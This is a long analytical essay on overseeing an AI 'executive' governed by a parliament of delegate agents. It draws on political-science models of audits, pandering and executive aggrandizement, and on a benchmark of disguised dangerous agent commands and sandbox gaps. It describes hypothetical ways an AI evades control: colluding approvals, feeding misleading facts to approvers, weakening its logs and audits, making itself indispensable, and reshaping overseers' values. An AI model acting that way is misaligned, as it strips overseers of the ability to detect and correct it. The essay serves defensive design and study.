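Bawn points out that the people who raise alarms are, by definition, those the decision affects. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) works out when a legislator can still learn from them. In its model, an agency proposes a change, and an informed outsider, who may lie, tells the legislator whether she would be better off with the change than with the existing policy. Four conditions make the report more informative: a penalty for lying, a chance that somebody will verify the report, similar aims, and actions that take effort or money from someone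 who knows the facts. Apart from extreme cases, no single condition is essential or sufficient, but if all four are missing the legislator learns nothing.

The expected penalty for a lie is the penalty if exposed multiplied by the chance of exposure. Suppose a delegation loses 20 units of computing time if somebody exposes its complaint as false, and the chance of exposure is 25 percent. The expected penalty is 5 units, so the delegation benefits from lying only if it stands to gain more than that. The other delegates can therefore believe a complaint about a campsite, where little is at stake, but a complaint that would reopen the whole boundary could still be a lie.

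If the executive has to give up part of its computing budget to propose a boundary change, the delegates can infer that it expects the change to matter, because nobody gives up resources for something that makes no difference to them. The required share has to be moderate, since one large enough to prevent proposals would amount to not delegating at all.

Lupia and McCubbins suggest using rival complainants to verify each other's reports. This suits a divided parliament, because the delegates who want 20 percent and those who want 80 have a strong incentive to expose each other's false claims. But reversing a departure, once it is exposed, still depends on the correction threshold.

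Complaints can also push the executive in one direction. *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (Hopenhayn and Lohmann, 1996) shows that uneven outside information leads to uneven political control. Suppose the executive wrongly refuses 18 permits an hour and wrongly grants another 18. Applicants notice refusals, and their complaints get 80 percent of the wrong ones corrected. Few people notice a wrongly granted permit in a remote valley, so complaints get only 10 percent of the wrong grants corrected. That leaves 3.6 wrong refusals and 16.2 wrong grants an hour, so an executive whose mistakes were balanced now causes drift towards development. The parliament should direct most of its inspections at granted permits, since nobody else is likely to check them.

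### Why nobody buys an audit that everybody wants

In the gridlock model, delegates lose control of the executive because they disagree. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard 2009) shows that principals can lose control of an agent even when they all want it to do the same thing.

Gailmard's model has two legislative principals, such as committees, and one agency working on a project that both value. The principals can see the project's total cost, but not whether a high figure reflects a difficult job or a lack of effort. Each can pay for an audit, which has some chance of revealing how difficult the job was. Both learn what the audit reveals, because committees keep track of one another's work, and each then decides how to reward or embarrass the agency. A principal that buys an audit therefore pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit.

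Suppose the 100 delegates sit in ten delegations, and an audit of the region's map costs 10 and is worth 3 to each delegation. The audit is worth 30 to all of them together, a net gain of 20. But a delegation that bought it alone would lose 7, so no delegation buys it.

A better audit may not solve the problem. If it were worth 6 to each delegation at the same cost, a delegation that bought it alone would still lose, and the parliament would now forgo a net gain of 50 instead of 20. Delegations don't buy an audit when it costs more than it is worth to any one of them but less than it is worth to all of them together. This range of costs runs from 3 to 30 for the original audit and from 6 to 60 for the better one. Gailmard proves that a higher chance of success widens the range in the two-principal model too.

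Better audits can leave the principals worse off. Suppose the principals are two delegations, an audit costs 1.5, and knowing the truth is worth 10 to each delegation. If an audit succeeds with probability π, the first audit is worth 10π to each delegation. A second is worth only 10π(1 − π), because it helps only when the first has failed.

| Chance that an audit succeeds | Value of a second audit to its buyer | Audits bought | Joint gain after costs |
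|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.600 | 2 | 16.2 |
| 85% | 1.275 | 1 | 15.5 |
| 95% | 0.475 | 1 | 17.5 |

When an audit's chance of success rises from 80 to 85 percent, a second audit is no longer worth its cost to the delegation that would pay for it, though it would still be worth 2.55 to the two delegations together. They give up the second audit when the success rate reaches about 82 percent, and their joint gain drops from about 16.3 to 14.8. The gain then climbs again, but a single audit does better than two audits did at 80 percent only once the success rate exceeds 88.5 percent.

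A shortage of audits also weakens the agent's incentives. In the model, the agent works until

marginal cost of effort = principals' joint saving − k × h,

where h is the cost of keeping the agent from exaggerating how hard its job is. After a successful audit, k is 0. It is 1 for a single principal without information and 2 for two such principals, because each cuts the reward it offers without counting the harm to the other. This part of the result matters only if the executive responds to rewards, but the shortage of audits would arise with any executive.

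Complaints can't always replace the missing audits. McCubbins and Schwartz treat such alarms as using almost no resources, but Gailmard suggests that outsiders may lack the information an audit would provide. A resident can report that the protected half is mostly marsh, but probably doesn't know whether the executive could have drawn a better map for the same money.

Gailmard finds that giving a few delegations the job of oversight can make the problem worse. The more of a principal's work consists of shared oversight, the larger the benefit to others that the principal ignores when deciding whether to audit. Gailmard cites suggestive evidence from Congress, where committees devoted to oversight had the least developed networks for gathering information.

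Other remedies change who pays or who benefits. The delegation that buys the audit could receive a reward of 8 from a common fund, which would raise its total gain to 11, against a cost of 10. The reward should be for doing the audit, not for finding a fault, or delegations will have a reason to invent faults. Repeated dealings may also let delegations take turns buying audits. In a machine, the simplest solution is to charge each delegation 1. The charge should be automatic, since delegates who benefit from drift would otherwise vote to cut it.

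### A common auditor

If each of the ten delegations contributes 1 unit, the parliament can fund a common auditor that gives each delegation an audit worth 3 units. The parliament still gains from an imperfect auditor if it delivers more than a third of the value of a full audit.

But the auditor is another agent whose work the delegates can't fully see. It might skip records, or misread the mandate in the same way as the executive because both run on the same model. It might also have its own preferences. An auditor that favours development could report every permit the executive wrongly refused and overlook many it wrongly granted.

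The delegates can test the auditor by planting known departures in a copy of the records. If they plant five, an auditor that examines only half the entries has a 3 percent chance of finding them all. To have a 95 percent chance of exposing an auditor that skips a tenth of the entries, they would need to plant 29. Planting equal numbers of wrong refusals and wrong grants would also show whether the auditor overlooks one kind more often than the other. As with tests of the executive, the method fails if the auditor can recognise the planted departures.

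Two auditors may catch fewer departures than one. Gailmard cites work by Ting showing that redundancy doesn't always make a bureaucracy more reliable, since each part may leave the work to the other. For example, an auditor that checks every entry and misses 20 percent of departures is better than two that each check a random half with the same skill, because each of the two finds only 40 percent and together they miss 36 percent. The delegates should therefore give each auditor its own set of planted departures and judge it by what it finds alone.

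*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that US government agencies using AI need both internal audit units and outside auditors. The outside auditors, such as Congress's Government Accountability Office, would examine AI-related failures and check whether the internal audits are adequate. A central office would concentrate on the systems with the greatest impact. For the region, the common auditor could review routine permits, while an auditor from outside the machine could examine boundary changes and the common auditor's own work.

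The worst result would be for delegates to ignore complaints because the auditor had reported no problems. The auditor should publish which entries it checked and how, so that any delegation can repeat a check at its own expense.

### When delegates reward the wrong decision

More checking doesn't always make an agent more faithful. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2014) describes cases where holding an agent to account makes it less likely to act in its principal's interests, even though both are rational. The principal knows less than the agent about what a decision will lead to, and is unsure how competent or well-intentioned the agent is. The agent therefore has a reason to do what the principal expects a good agent to do, which may differ from what is best.

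Suppose the delegates ask whether managed forests count as undeveloped under their mandate. The answer depends on a long record of debate, which the executive has read in full and most delegates haven't. The delegates think there is a 70 percent chance that the record excludes managed forests, and an 80 percent chance that their executive is faithful and will report whatever the record supports. If it isn't faithful, they think it is biased towards development and will always report that managed forests count as undeveloped.

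The executive answers that the forests count. This disappoints the 60 delegates who want at least half the land protected, and it also looks suspicious. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the executive is faithful is now

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.55.

If the delegates withdraw standing authority from any executive they consider less than 60 percent likely to be faithful, this executive loses its authority. But a faithful executive would have given the same answer whenever the record supported it. Under this rule, the delegates penalize the executive for reading the record correctly, even though their own reasoning is sound given what they know.

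An executive that wants to keep its authority will therefore exclude managed forests whatever the record supports, and will be right 70 percent of the time. Without the threat, a faithful executive would always be right and a biased one would be right 30 percent of the time, for an average of 86 percent. The threat therefore reduces accuracy by 16 percentage points. It also stops the delegates from learning anything about the executive, because a faithful one and a biased one now give the same answer. With these figures, the threat improves accuracy only if the chance of a biased executive is above about 43 percent.

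If the executive's developers train it on the delegates' approval ratings, it could learn to give popular readings even without aiming to keep its position.

Gersen and Stephenson call this pandering and identify four related problems. In the region, they might look like this:

| Problem | What the executive might do |
|---|---|
| Posturing | Make a bold boundary change to look capable, when a cautious one would be better |
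| Persistence | Keep a boundary after a flood, because moving it would suggest that the first map was wrong |
| Populism | Treat an unpopular mining company more harshly than the delegates would want if they knew the facts |
| Political correctness | Give a sympathetic group, such as flooded households, more than the delegates would think justified |

One remedy for pandering is to reduce accountability for some decisions, for example by giving them to a more independent body, lengthening an agent's term or revealing less about its choices. Revealing less conflicts with the need for complete records, but a parliament can keep every record and change what delegates use to judge the executive. For example, if a court first rules on whether managed forests count, delegates can penalise wrong readings rather than unwelcome ones. The court should also review some popular readings, or pandering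 will remain the safest choice for an unsure executive.

Gersen and Stephenson warn that adding an overseer can make matters worse. For example, an executive that expects the court to correct its mistakes could give the popular answer every time and leave the court to announce the unpopular ones. If the delegates could cut the court's resources, the court would have the same reason to give popular answers.

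### Agents that approve one another's requests

Audits find departures after they happen, but a parliament can also require approval before an action goes ahead. Jing tested this idea, known as separation of duties, on agents that run commands on a computer. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate, which is ordinary software with fixed rules, allows it, refuses it or asks for confirmation. An executor carries out approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log.

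Jing's benchmark includes 54 ordinary tasks and 117 disguised dangerous commands, such as an attempt to delete a protected file by using an alternative form of its name.

| Arrangement | Disguised attacks permitted | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| A gate that looks for forbidden text | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

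A sandbox is an operating system restriction on which files a program can change. It accounts for the fall from 30.8 to 7.7 percent, so dividing the work among four roles was not enough by itself. A parliament should likewise restrict which land registry records its executive can access, as well as having another component approve its requests.

An executive taking 36,000 legitimate actions an hour would have 4,000 of them refused at the sandbox arrangement's refusal rate. All six refusals in the benchmark happened because the gate permitted work in places that the sandbox had closed off, so a designer might avoid many refusals by giving the gate and the sandbox the same boundaries.

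The 7.7 percent figure comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran some of the attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 succeeded, almost the same rate, but they weren't the five the simulation had predicted. One attack deleted a file outside the permitted area because the sandbox didn't protect files on another drive.

Jing also gave three models written instructions to seek approval before dangerous actions, without a gate. Claude Opus 5 let through 89.8 percent of the 59 disguised attacks it received, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 94.9 percent and GPT-6 Astra all of them. These figures count a request for confirmation as letting the attack through, assuming that an agent working alone would grant its own request. The models would have done better with delegates available to answer.

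That assumption points to a weakness in any parliament made of agents. Jing quotes an industry analysis warning that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests "by routing through each other". For instance, the executive could ask a map-drawing agent to approve a boundary change, and then approve that agent's request for more computing time. The log would show two separate approvals, although neither agent had really checked the other. Jing didn't test collusion between agents, so the benchmark doesn't estimate how often this would happen.

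Even without collusion, an executive could keep asking approvers until one agreed. Suppose each approver wrongly accepts 10 percent of bad requests, independently of the others. An executive that can try ten approvers has a 65 percent chance of getting a bad request accepted. A designer can prevent this by choosing the approver at random and making a refusal final unless the delegates reverse it. The executive should also never approve requests from an agent that approves the executive's requests.

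An approval must also apply to one particular action. Jing's first version checked only the description of an approved action, so an agent could get a harmless file approved and replace it before it ran. When the executor checked the file itself, the system blocked 90.3 percent of such tampering, up from 61.3 percent. Another version let agents reuse old approvals until Jing made each one valid only once. In the region, the registry should accept only the exact map the delegates approved, and only once.

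Jing found these faults by running attacks rather than by reviewing the design. One was a programming error that made the system look safer by causing it to refuse legitimate actions.

### Facts that the executive supplies

An honest approver with perfect rules will still make mistakes if the requester controls what the approver is told. Suppose the rules allow a road only on land that is already developed, and the executive describes a plot of old forest as developed. The approver applies the rule correctly and allows the road. Checking that the executive builds exactly the approved road won't reveal the mistake, because it is the description of the land that is false.

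*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) addresses this with the AAM/5C model, a design for company systems in which AI agents act on their own. The model gives each step of an action to a different component. A reasoning agent proposes the action, a policy engine decides whether to allow it, and another component issues a permit that is valid for a limited time. A checkpoint then verifies the permit before the action runs, and refuses the action if any check fails.

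The proposing agent also sends the policy engine the context for its proposal. The engine follows fixed rules and always gives the same answer to the same inputs, so an agent that can't change the rules may still change the answer by changing the inputs. Goujon therefore requires attested inputs, meaning that components the proposer doesn't control must confirm the facts. Goujon argues that as long as those components are intact, no part of the system other than the policy engine can by itself widen the range of permitted actions.

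For the road, the approver would get a digitally signed and dated record of the plot's status from the land registry and compare it with a recent satellite image from another source. The executive could still explain why it wanted the road, but the approver wouldn't rely on its description of the land.

Attestation shows where a fact came from, not whether it is true. If the registry wrongly classifies timber plantations as undeveloped, its signed records will contain that mistake. The risk of error also grows with the number of facts a decision depends on. If a decision depends on five facts and each source is wrong 2 percent of the time, independently of the others, almost 10 percent of such decisions will rest on at least one false fact.

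The executive could also mislead the approver using only true facts, for example by sending a signed image taken before a forest grew back or by leaving out a survey that found a rare species. The rules should specify which facts each kind of decision needs and how recent they must be, and the approver should collect them itself.

Goujon presents the model as a concept and reports no measurements. One of the model's targets is to decide on, issue and verify a permit within half a second in 95 percent of cases. If every check took half a second, an executive taking 10 actions a second would have about five waiting for approval at any moment. That would be manageable, but half a second is too short to ask the delegates, so they would have to settle the rules and the list of required facts in advance.

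## Recognising and reversing a gradual growth of executive power

An executive may be able to weaken the audits, approvals and halts that protect the delegates. Suppose it keeps 50 percent of the region undeveloped, as the parliament decided. During the same year, it asks for permission to shorten its logs, choose which auditor reviews its permits, and schedule the delegates' meetings. Each change would save time, and the delegates agree to all of them. The auditors find no departure from the mandate. But if the executive now began to protect only 45 percent, the delegates would have more trouble noticing the change and meeting to discuss it.

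Nobody has studied this in a parliamentary AI. The evidence comes from mathematical models of politics and from the record of real governments.

### How aggrandizement differs from drift

Political scientists call this process executive aggrandizement. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) defines it as elected executives weakening the checks on their power one by one, through changes that make it harder for opponents to challenge what the executive wants. It is slower than a coup, and the same executive stays in office. Each change is legal, either approved by a vote or decreed by a freely elected official, so the executive can claim a democratic mandate for it.

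In Turkey, for example, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won a referendum in 2010 on two dozen constitutional changes, one of which let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. In Ecuador, 82 percent of voters backed Rafael Correa's proposal for an assembly to write a new constitution. Correa then persuaded the assembly to send Congress into permanent recess and take over its work. Sudden seizures of power have become rarer. Bermeo counts five elected leaders who suspended their country's constitution outright in the 1990s, but only one democracy where this happened between 2000 and 2013.

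Drift is a departure from one mandate, while aggrandizement weakens the delegates' means of correcting any departure. An executive that protects 45 percent after a vote for 50 has drifted, but it has not gained power if it leaves its logs and the halt procedure alone. The executive that shortened its logs and chose its auditor gained power while still following its mandate. Comparing the map with the mandate will reveal drift, but finding aggrandizement requires comparing this year's rules with last year's.

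The correction threshold shows how harmless the early steps can look. Suppose the executive keeps proposing to raise the threshold by one vote, starting from 51, to prevent needless corrections. The first nine increases make no difference, because the 60 delegates who want at least 50 percent can still correct the executive. The tenth takes the threshold to 61, and the executive can then go as low as 20 percent. Delegates who judged the tenth increase by the first nine would approve it.

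### Why small steps succeed

*Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) combines recent models of this process into one with three players: an executive in office, a restrainer such as a court or an opposition party, and the electorate. The status quo is at 0, and the executive can choose only policies within a distance z of it.

First, the executive proposes to extend this limit by an amount ρ. The restrainer can let the proposal pass or oppose it. Opposing it adds c to the restrainer's loss and defeats the proposal with probability q. If the proposal passes, the limit becomes z + ρ, and the executive may also become harder to vote out. The executive then picks a policy within the limit, and the electorate decides whether to keep supporting the executive. If the executive loses office, the status quo returns. Each player's loss from the final policy is the square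 of its distance from the policy that player wants.

In a parliamentary AI, the delegates are both restrainer and electorate. To simplify, suppose there is no election and the policy is the number of points by which the executive departs from its mandate. All the delegates want 0, and the executive always acts at the edge of its authority. Resisting a step costs 50 and succeeds half the time. The delegates therefore resist only if

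½ × [(z + ρ)² − z²] > 50,

that is, if the step would add more than 100 to their loss.

At z = 10, the delegates' loss is 100. The executive can move to 14.1 without resistance, because that adds only 100 to the loss. It can then move to 17.3, 20.0, 22.4, 24.5, 26.5, 28.3 and finally 30, adding about 100 each time. The eight steps together add 800. If the executive jumped straight from 10 to 30, the delegates would resist, because a half chance of avoiding a loss of 800 is worth 400.

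Making resistance cheaper or more effective slows the executive down but doesn't stop it.

| Cost of resisting a step | Chance that resistance succeeds | Unresisted steps needed to get from 10 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 4 |
| 50 | 50% | 8 |
| 25 | 50% | 16 |
| 25 | 100% | 32 |

The time between steps matters as much as their number. Taking 32 steps requires more than two and a half years if the parliament considers changes to the executive's powers once a month, but only about half a minute if the executive can make a proposal every second.

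These delegates look only at the next step and the next round. Suppose instead they know that the executive will take one step per round until it reaches 30. Blocking the first step for one round also delays all the later ones, so each of the next eight rounds is 100 better. A half chance of gaining 800 is worth far more than the 50 they lose by resisting, so they resist. The same reasoning applies to every step but the last, where the expected gain only equals the loss. But if the executive can try again after each defeat, it still reaches 30, in an average of 15 rounds instead of 8. Foresight can stop the executive altogether only if a successful refusal rules out later attempts.

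Disagreement among the delegates makes resistance less likely. In one of the models that Grillo and colleagues review, voters with extreme views tolerate an executive who manipulates elections if they get a policy closer to what they want. In the region, the 40 delegates who want 20 percent have a similar reason to accept weaker checks on an executive that prefers 30 percent.

### Approvals that last forever

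Even a court that looks ahead and can refuse permanently may give in to an executive's claims. *Executive Absolutism* (Howell, Shepsle and Wolton, 2020) models an executive whose authority over some area runs from 0 to 1. Each round, the executive claims an amount of authority, and a court approves or rejects the claim. Approval sets a permanent precedent, while rejection leaves the executive with the authority it already had and bars it from ever gaining more. The court wants the executive to have limited authority in ordinary times but more during wars, disasters or economic slumps, which arrive at random.

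The executive eventually gets full authority in every equilibrium of this model. Even in the quietest times, the court will approve a small enough claim, because refusing it would leave the executive unable to respond to any future emergency.

A simplified example shows how a sensible court can reason its way there. Suppose each claim makes every ordinary round worse by 0.05 from then on. The court discounts the distant future, so it values this lasting harm at 5 in total. There is also a 1 percent chance that a flood in the next round will require extra powers, which would then save 1,000. Keeping the option of extra powers open for one more round is therefore worth 10, so the court approves the claim. It faces the same choice in every later round and approves each time for the same reason. After 1,000 claims, every ordinary round is worse by 50, while keeping the option open is still worth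 only 10 a round.

Howell and colleagues also try a gentler rule, under which a court that rejects a claim can still approve a smaller one later. The court behaves much as before. Approvals are permanent under both rules, which suggests that a parliament should let approvals expire. If its court can respond to a flood by granting wide powers that end automatically after six hours, it can refuse a permanent extension without leaving the region unprotected.

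An executive might also act without seeking authority. Howell and Wolton (2018), in *The Politician's Province*, distinguish politicians who first obtain legal authority from those who intervene without it and hope that their action becomes a precedent. If the region's executive moves a boundary without permission and nobody complains, it could later cite this as proof that it may move boundaries. The parliament's rules should state that an unchallenged action does not authorise later ones.

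### The record of assemblies and executives

If executive authority only ever grew, executives would gain power relative to legislatures almost everywhere. Chaisty and Power (2021) tested this in *Does Power Always Flow to the Executive?* on 2,020 country-years in democracies and semi-democracies from 1976 to 2014. They used experts' yearly ratings of how well each assembly could scrutinise its executive, and of who could propose and pass laws in practice.

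| | Assembly gained | No change | Executive gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 15.3% | 74.9% | 9.9% |
| Lawmaking | 4.3% | 91.1% | 4.6% |

Years in which assemblies gained oversight power outnumbered years in which executives did by about three to two, while gains in lawmaking power were nearly even. Economic crises didn't consistently help executives, contrary to a common theory. In the most democratic countries, the balance of power tended to stay the same.

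This is good evidence that the growth of executive power can be stopped, but weaker evidence about how bad the growth is when it occurs. The study counts changes without measuring their size, so several small gains by an assembly can outweigh one large gain by an executive. It also excludes years in which a country wasn't at least semi-democratic, so it misses any further gains by an executive that has taken over completely.

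An assembly's resources may help explain which side gains. Bolton and Thrower argue in *Checks in the balance* that Congress and the US state legislatures need both the opportunity and the means to constrain presidents and governors, and that executive power will prevail without them. In the simplified model, a legislature with more staff and expertise would find it easier to resist and be more likely to succeed. Delegates likewise need computing time and direct access to records as well as the right to vote. An executive that controls their computing budget could leave them too weak to exercise their powers, even if it changed none of the rules.

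In Peru, power has shifted both ways between the president and Congress. President Alberto Fujimori suspended the constitution in 1992, in one of the five cases Bermeo counts. In 2000 Congress removed Fujimori and made its own head interim president, which Chaisty and Power list as a gain for legislative oversight. Congress later removed other presidents, including Martín Vizcarra in 2020 and Pedro Castillo in 2022, after Castillo tried to dissolve it.

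Sosa-Villagarcia, Incio and Arce (2025) argue in *The Rise of Legislative Authoritarianism* that even fragmented groups in a legislature can concentrate power, which gives democracies another way to decline. Observers used to welcome quarrels between the legislature and the president because these kept presidents from becoming too powerful. In a parliamentary AI, the delegates are supposed to have the final say over the executive, but a temporary majority could abuse that power by threatening to remove the executive unless it ignores a bargain that protects the other delegates.

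### When an executive declines to spend

An executive can also gain power by failing to act. In the United States, Congress decides what the government spends money on, and presidents have sometimes refused to spend the money, a practice called impoundment. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who asks Congress to cancel funding can withhold the money for up to 45 days while Congress decides. GAO's *What is a “Pocket Rescission” and is It Legal?* explains the pocket rescission, in which the president asks so close to the end of the fiscal year on 30 September that the money expires before the 45 days are over.

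In 2025 the Trump administration used a similar manoeuvre to cancel more than $4 billion of foreign aid. The Supreme Court let the cancellation go ahead, saying that the law didn't appear to allow the lawsuit challenging it, but that this wasn't a final decision on the merits. On 25 September 2026 the president asked to cancel another $810 million for health, education and other programmes. The House was in recess until after the elections, according to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026), so it had no practical way to consider the request in time.

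The White House argues that the 1974 Act permits pocket rescissions because it doesn't expressly prohibit them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reads the Act as requiring the money to be available unless Congress passes a bill cancelling it. But White House officials say GAO's opinions don't bind them, and Roll Call expected the opinion to have little effect unless GAO went to court. Senate Democrats tried and failed to block the cancellation, according to Talking Points Memo's *Russ Vought Insists He Has a Neat Trick to Override Congress*.

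Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026) reports that several states, housing groups and education grantees sued in the last days of September. In one case, federal judge Jia Cobb suspended the 30 September deadline for $56 million of housing grants. That kept the money from lapsing during the lawsuit, but Cobb didn't decide whether the cancellation was legal. *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds* (Hood-Nuño, 2026) gives Cobb's reasons. *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule* (Lieberman, 2026) reports that other judges had ruled against the administration in September over cancelled teacher-training grants and withheld money for education research. The legality of pocket rescissions was still unsettled in early October.

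Failing to spend money on one programme is drift, but a general power to cancel spending late in the year would be aggrandizement, because it would apply to every future budget. The housing groups' lawsuit, National Urban League's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), accuses the administration of claiming that sending a proposal to cancel the money is enough to cancel it. The 2026 cancellation was only about a fifth the size of the 2025 one, but accepting it would strengthen the same claim.

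A parliament could create this problem with the expiry dates and temporary holds that are meant to restrain its executive. Suppose the delegates order it to replant a valley by the end of the month. Five minutes before the deadline, it proposes cancelling the order and stops work while it waits for their answer. The delegates can't meet in time, so the order lapses without anyone having voted against it. The parliament can prevent this by letting the executive's permissions expire but keeping its duties in force until it has carried them out or the delegates release it. If a duty must have a deadline, a proposal to cancel it should extend the deadline by at least as long as the work stops.

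The dispute also shows the limits of an auditor that can only give opinions, since GAO's finding didn't restore the money. An auditor in a parliamentary AI could have the power to suspend a deadline while the court considers its report, as Judge Cobb did for the housing grants.

### Warning signs in an AI

Grillo and colleagues define backsliding as weakening the rules on who can vote, run for office, make the executive provide information, or block its actions. Each of these has a counterpart in a parliamentary AI, where backsliding can also happen through retraining.

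| Question | Safer arrangement | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who can edit the logs? | Components can add entries but not change them | The executive deletes or summarises old entries to save space |
| Who can call a vote? | Any ten delegates can, and regular meetings happen automatically | The executive sets the timetable or screens motions |
| Who decides how many seats each value system gets? | The delegates, under rules they have voted for | The executive selects the evidence used to revise credences |
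| Who can block an action? | A small group can halt it for an hour | Halts need more votes, or more actions count as emergencies |
| Who can replace the executive? | The delegates choose from several tested candidates | The executive recommends the only candidate |
| Who retrains the executive? | A separate component, with data the delegates approve | The executive selects examples from its own past decisions |

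Delegates can judge any change to the executive's powers by whether they could still detect a later departure from their instructions and reverse it with the same number of votes. Letting the executive issue 100 permits a day instead of 50 need not be dangerous, because the delegates can still inspect the permits and restore the old limit. If they let it choose its auditor, the number of permits doesn't change, but they become less likely to hear about the bad ones.

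The delegates should compare the executive's current powers with both its original powers and last month's. Suppose 1 percent of its actions take place under emergency rules, and the share grows by a tenth each month. The first increase is only 0.1 of a percentage point, but after two years the share is almost 10 percent. A register of the original powers and every change to them would make this growth easy to see.

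The register is more useful if a successful challenge restores the executive's original powers instead of undoing only the latest step. In the simplified model, where delegates resist only if they expect to save at least the 50 they lose by resisting, the step from 14.1 to 17.3 adds just 100 to their loss. But if successful resistance would return the executive to 10, it would save them 200. With a half chance of success, the expected saving is 100, so even short-sighted delegates resist the second step. Delegates can still approve a larger role for the executive and make that the new baseline, but this should require a separate vote.

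The delegates also shouldn't take mild use of a new power as proof that granting it was safe. In another model that Grillo and colleagues describe, an executive weakens democracy, makes voters fear what will follow, and then wins their support by choosing a moderate policy. Similarly, an executive could obtain unlimited authority over permits and use it carefully for a year. The delegates would be relieved, but they would be no better protected in the second year.

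Grillo and colleagues also review a model in which an authoritarian government stays in power by censoring news so that voters overestimate the danger. If the region's executive runs the only flood sensors, it could similarly withhold readings to justify its emergency powers. A separate component should operate some of the sensors and be able to declare the emergency over.

### Removing the executive

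If the delegates discover that the executive has weakened their checks on it, they need a way to remove it. A vote of no confidence by simple majority would let them do this, but in a divided parliament it can also remove a faithful executive. Suppose the executive keeps 50 percent of the region undeveloped. The 40 delegates who want 20 percent and the 25 who want 80 percent are all dissatisfied, so they could remove it by 65 votes to 35 and then discover that they disagree about its successor.

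Germany avoids this by requiring its parliament to elect a new chancellor in the same vote that removes the old one. Under that rule, the 40 and the 25 can't agree on a successor, because any figure below 50 is worse for one group and any figure above it is worse for the other. But if the executive moves to 30, the 60 delegates who want at least 50 percent can agree on a successor that will return to 50. The rule protects a faithful executive less well when several questions are at stake, because opposing groups can trade concessions to agree on a replacement. The rule should have an exception for an executive that has tampered with the logs or the vote, so that the delegates could remove it at once and leave a simple backup program in charge of routine work.

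The removal threshold should stay at 51 votes even if changing policy takes more. Weakening a check should be harder than restoring one. If three groups hold 40, 35 and 25 votes, a threshold of 76 for weakening a check would require some support from every group, while a threshold of 51 for restoring it would let any two groups do so together.

When an executive's appointment expires, as when a permission expires, its supporters must find the votes to renew it. But they may be able to abolish the expiry date. In Ecuador, President Correa's party won 73 percent of legislative seats in 2013, more than the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution, and in 2015 the legislature voted to end presidential term limits. The rule that ends an appointment therefore needs the same protection as the checks on the executive.

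Expiry may do little to restrain an executive that expects to be renewed. When Howell and colleagues added changes of government to their model, the prospect of losing office could limit an executive's authority only if its chance of staying on was below some threshold, itself below one half. Below that threshold, the executive has a reason to leave its successor with less power. A parliament that renews its executive nine times out of ten would not get this benefit. Choosing at random among three candidates would lower the incumbent's chance to a third, but each change would disrupt the work. The incentive also disappears if the successor is a copy of the old executive, or if the executive doesn't care what happens after it leaves.

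### Dividing the executive

Another option is to appoint several executives. One could issue permits, a second could manage the land registry, and a third could make payments. An executive that drew a false map would still need the registry manager's cooperation to make it official. The delegates could also check each executive against the others' records.

Grillo and colleagues review a model of two political parties in which each refrains from tilting elections in its own favour as long as the other does too. This works only if neither could gain much by cheating and both could gain about the same amount. Executives with unequal powers would therefore be less likely to restrain one another. If the payments executive also controlled the computing budgets of the other two executives, they couldn't credibly threaten it.

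Dividing the executive can also cause problems. After a flood, the permits executive might suspend construction while the payments executive kept paying the builders. The executives might also approve one another's requests without checking them. Division makes most sense where one component would otherwise control both an action and the evidence about it, for example, both building roads and recording which land is developed.

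### Keeping a replacement ready

The right to remove an executive is of little use if nothing else can do its job. An executive could make itself indispensable without any formal change in its powers, for example by storing the only complete map or arranging contracts that depend on its own passwords. The delegates would then keep it even if they no longer trusted it, because removing it would harm the region more than keeping it.

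The parliament can prevent a gradual growth of executive power by rehearsing the executive's replacement. Once a month, a standby executive could take over routine permits for an hour while the regular one had no access to the registry. If the standby couldn't find the records or issue a permit, the delegates would know what to fix before they needed a real replacement. A human government can't easily remove its leader for an hour to test what stops working. The rehearsals should happen at unpredictable times, because otherwise the executive could hand over the missing records just before each one.

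The delegates should also control how each candidate is created. They need copies of several models, a test that the current executive didn't write, and access permissions that another component can cancel. If the executive's past decisions become training data for its successor, the successor may learn the same preferences. Even without retraining, a new executive can copy a drifting predecessor if it inherits its records uncorrected. The standby should therefore start from the mandates, the original register of powers and an independently checked map.

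### Where governments are a poor guide

Human executives have careers, supporters and often a desire for power. Grillo and colleagues avoid the term "democratic erosion" because it suggests that backsliding happens by itself, whereas all the theories they discuss involve people pursuing goals. A software executive might have no such goal and still weaken its checks. If training rewards it for finishing tasks quickly, it may learn to propose shorter reviews and fewer meetings because reviews and meetings cause delays. The step-by-step model still describes what the delegates would tolerate from it. But threats of removal might have no effect on it, so the parliament would have to correct its training instead.

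The frequencies in Chaisty and Power's study don't apply to a parliamentary AI either, because they describe yearly changes in human institutions, which adjust slowly. Erdoğan's government began changing the press laws in 2004 and was still changing the rules for judges ten years later, which gave opponents time to see a pattern. Software could make a similar number of changes in a minute. A parliament should therefore limit how many changes to the executive's powers it will consider in a month, and require a delay between a proposal and the vote.

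People outside a government can also refuse to cooperate with it. Civil servants can leak documents, courts can rule against a president, and citizens can protest. In a parliamentary AI, the delegates, court and auditor may all run on computers that the executive manages. The parties that built the system should therefore control the hardware themselves and keep a copy of the rules where the executive can't reach it.

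A president can pressure legislators or help elect new ones, but can't rewrite the values of those in office. An executive with access to the delegates' training could do this to the delegates. It could, for example, turn the 25 delegates who want 80 percent into delegates who want 20. The 20 percent group would then have 65 votes, enough to change the mandate openly and lawfully. Comparing the executive's actions with the mandate would reveal no drift, because the executive would be following the new vote exactly. To catch the change, somebody outside the system has to keep the original delegates and regularly ask them and their successors the same questions.
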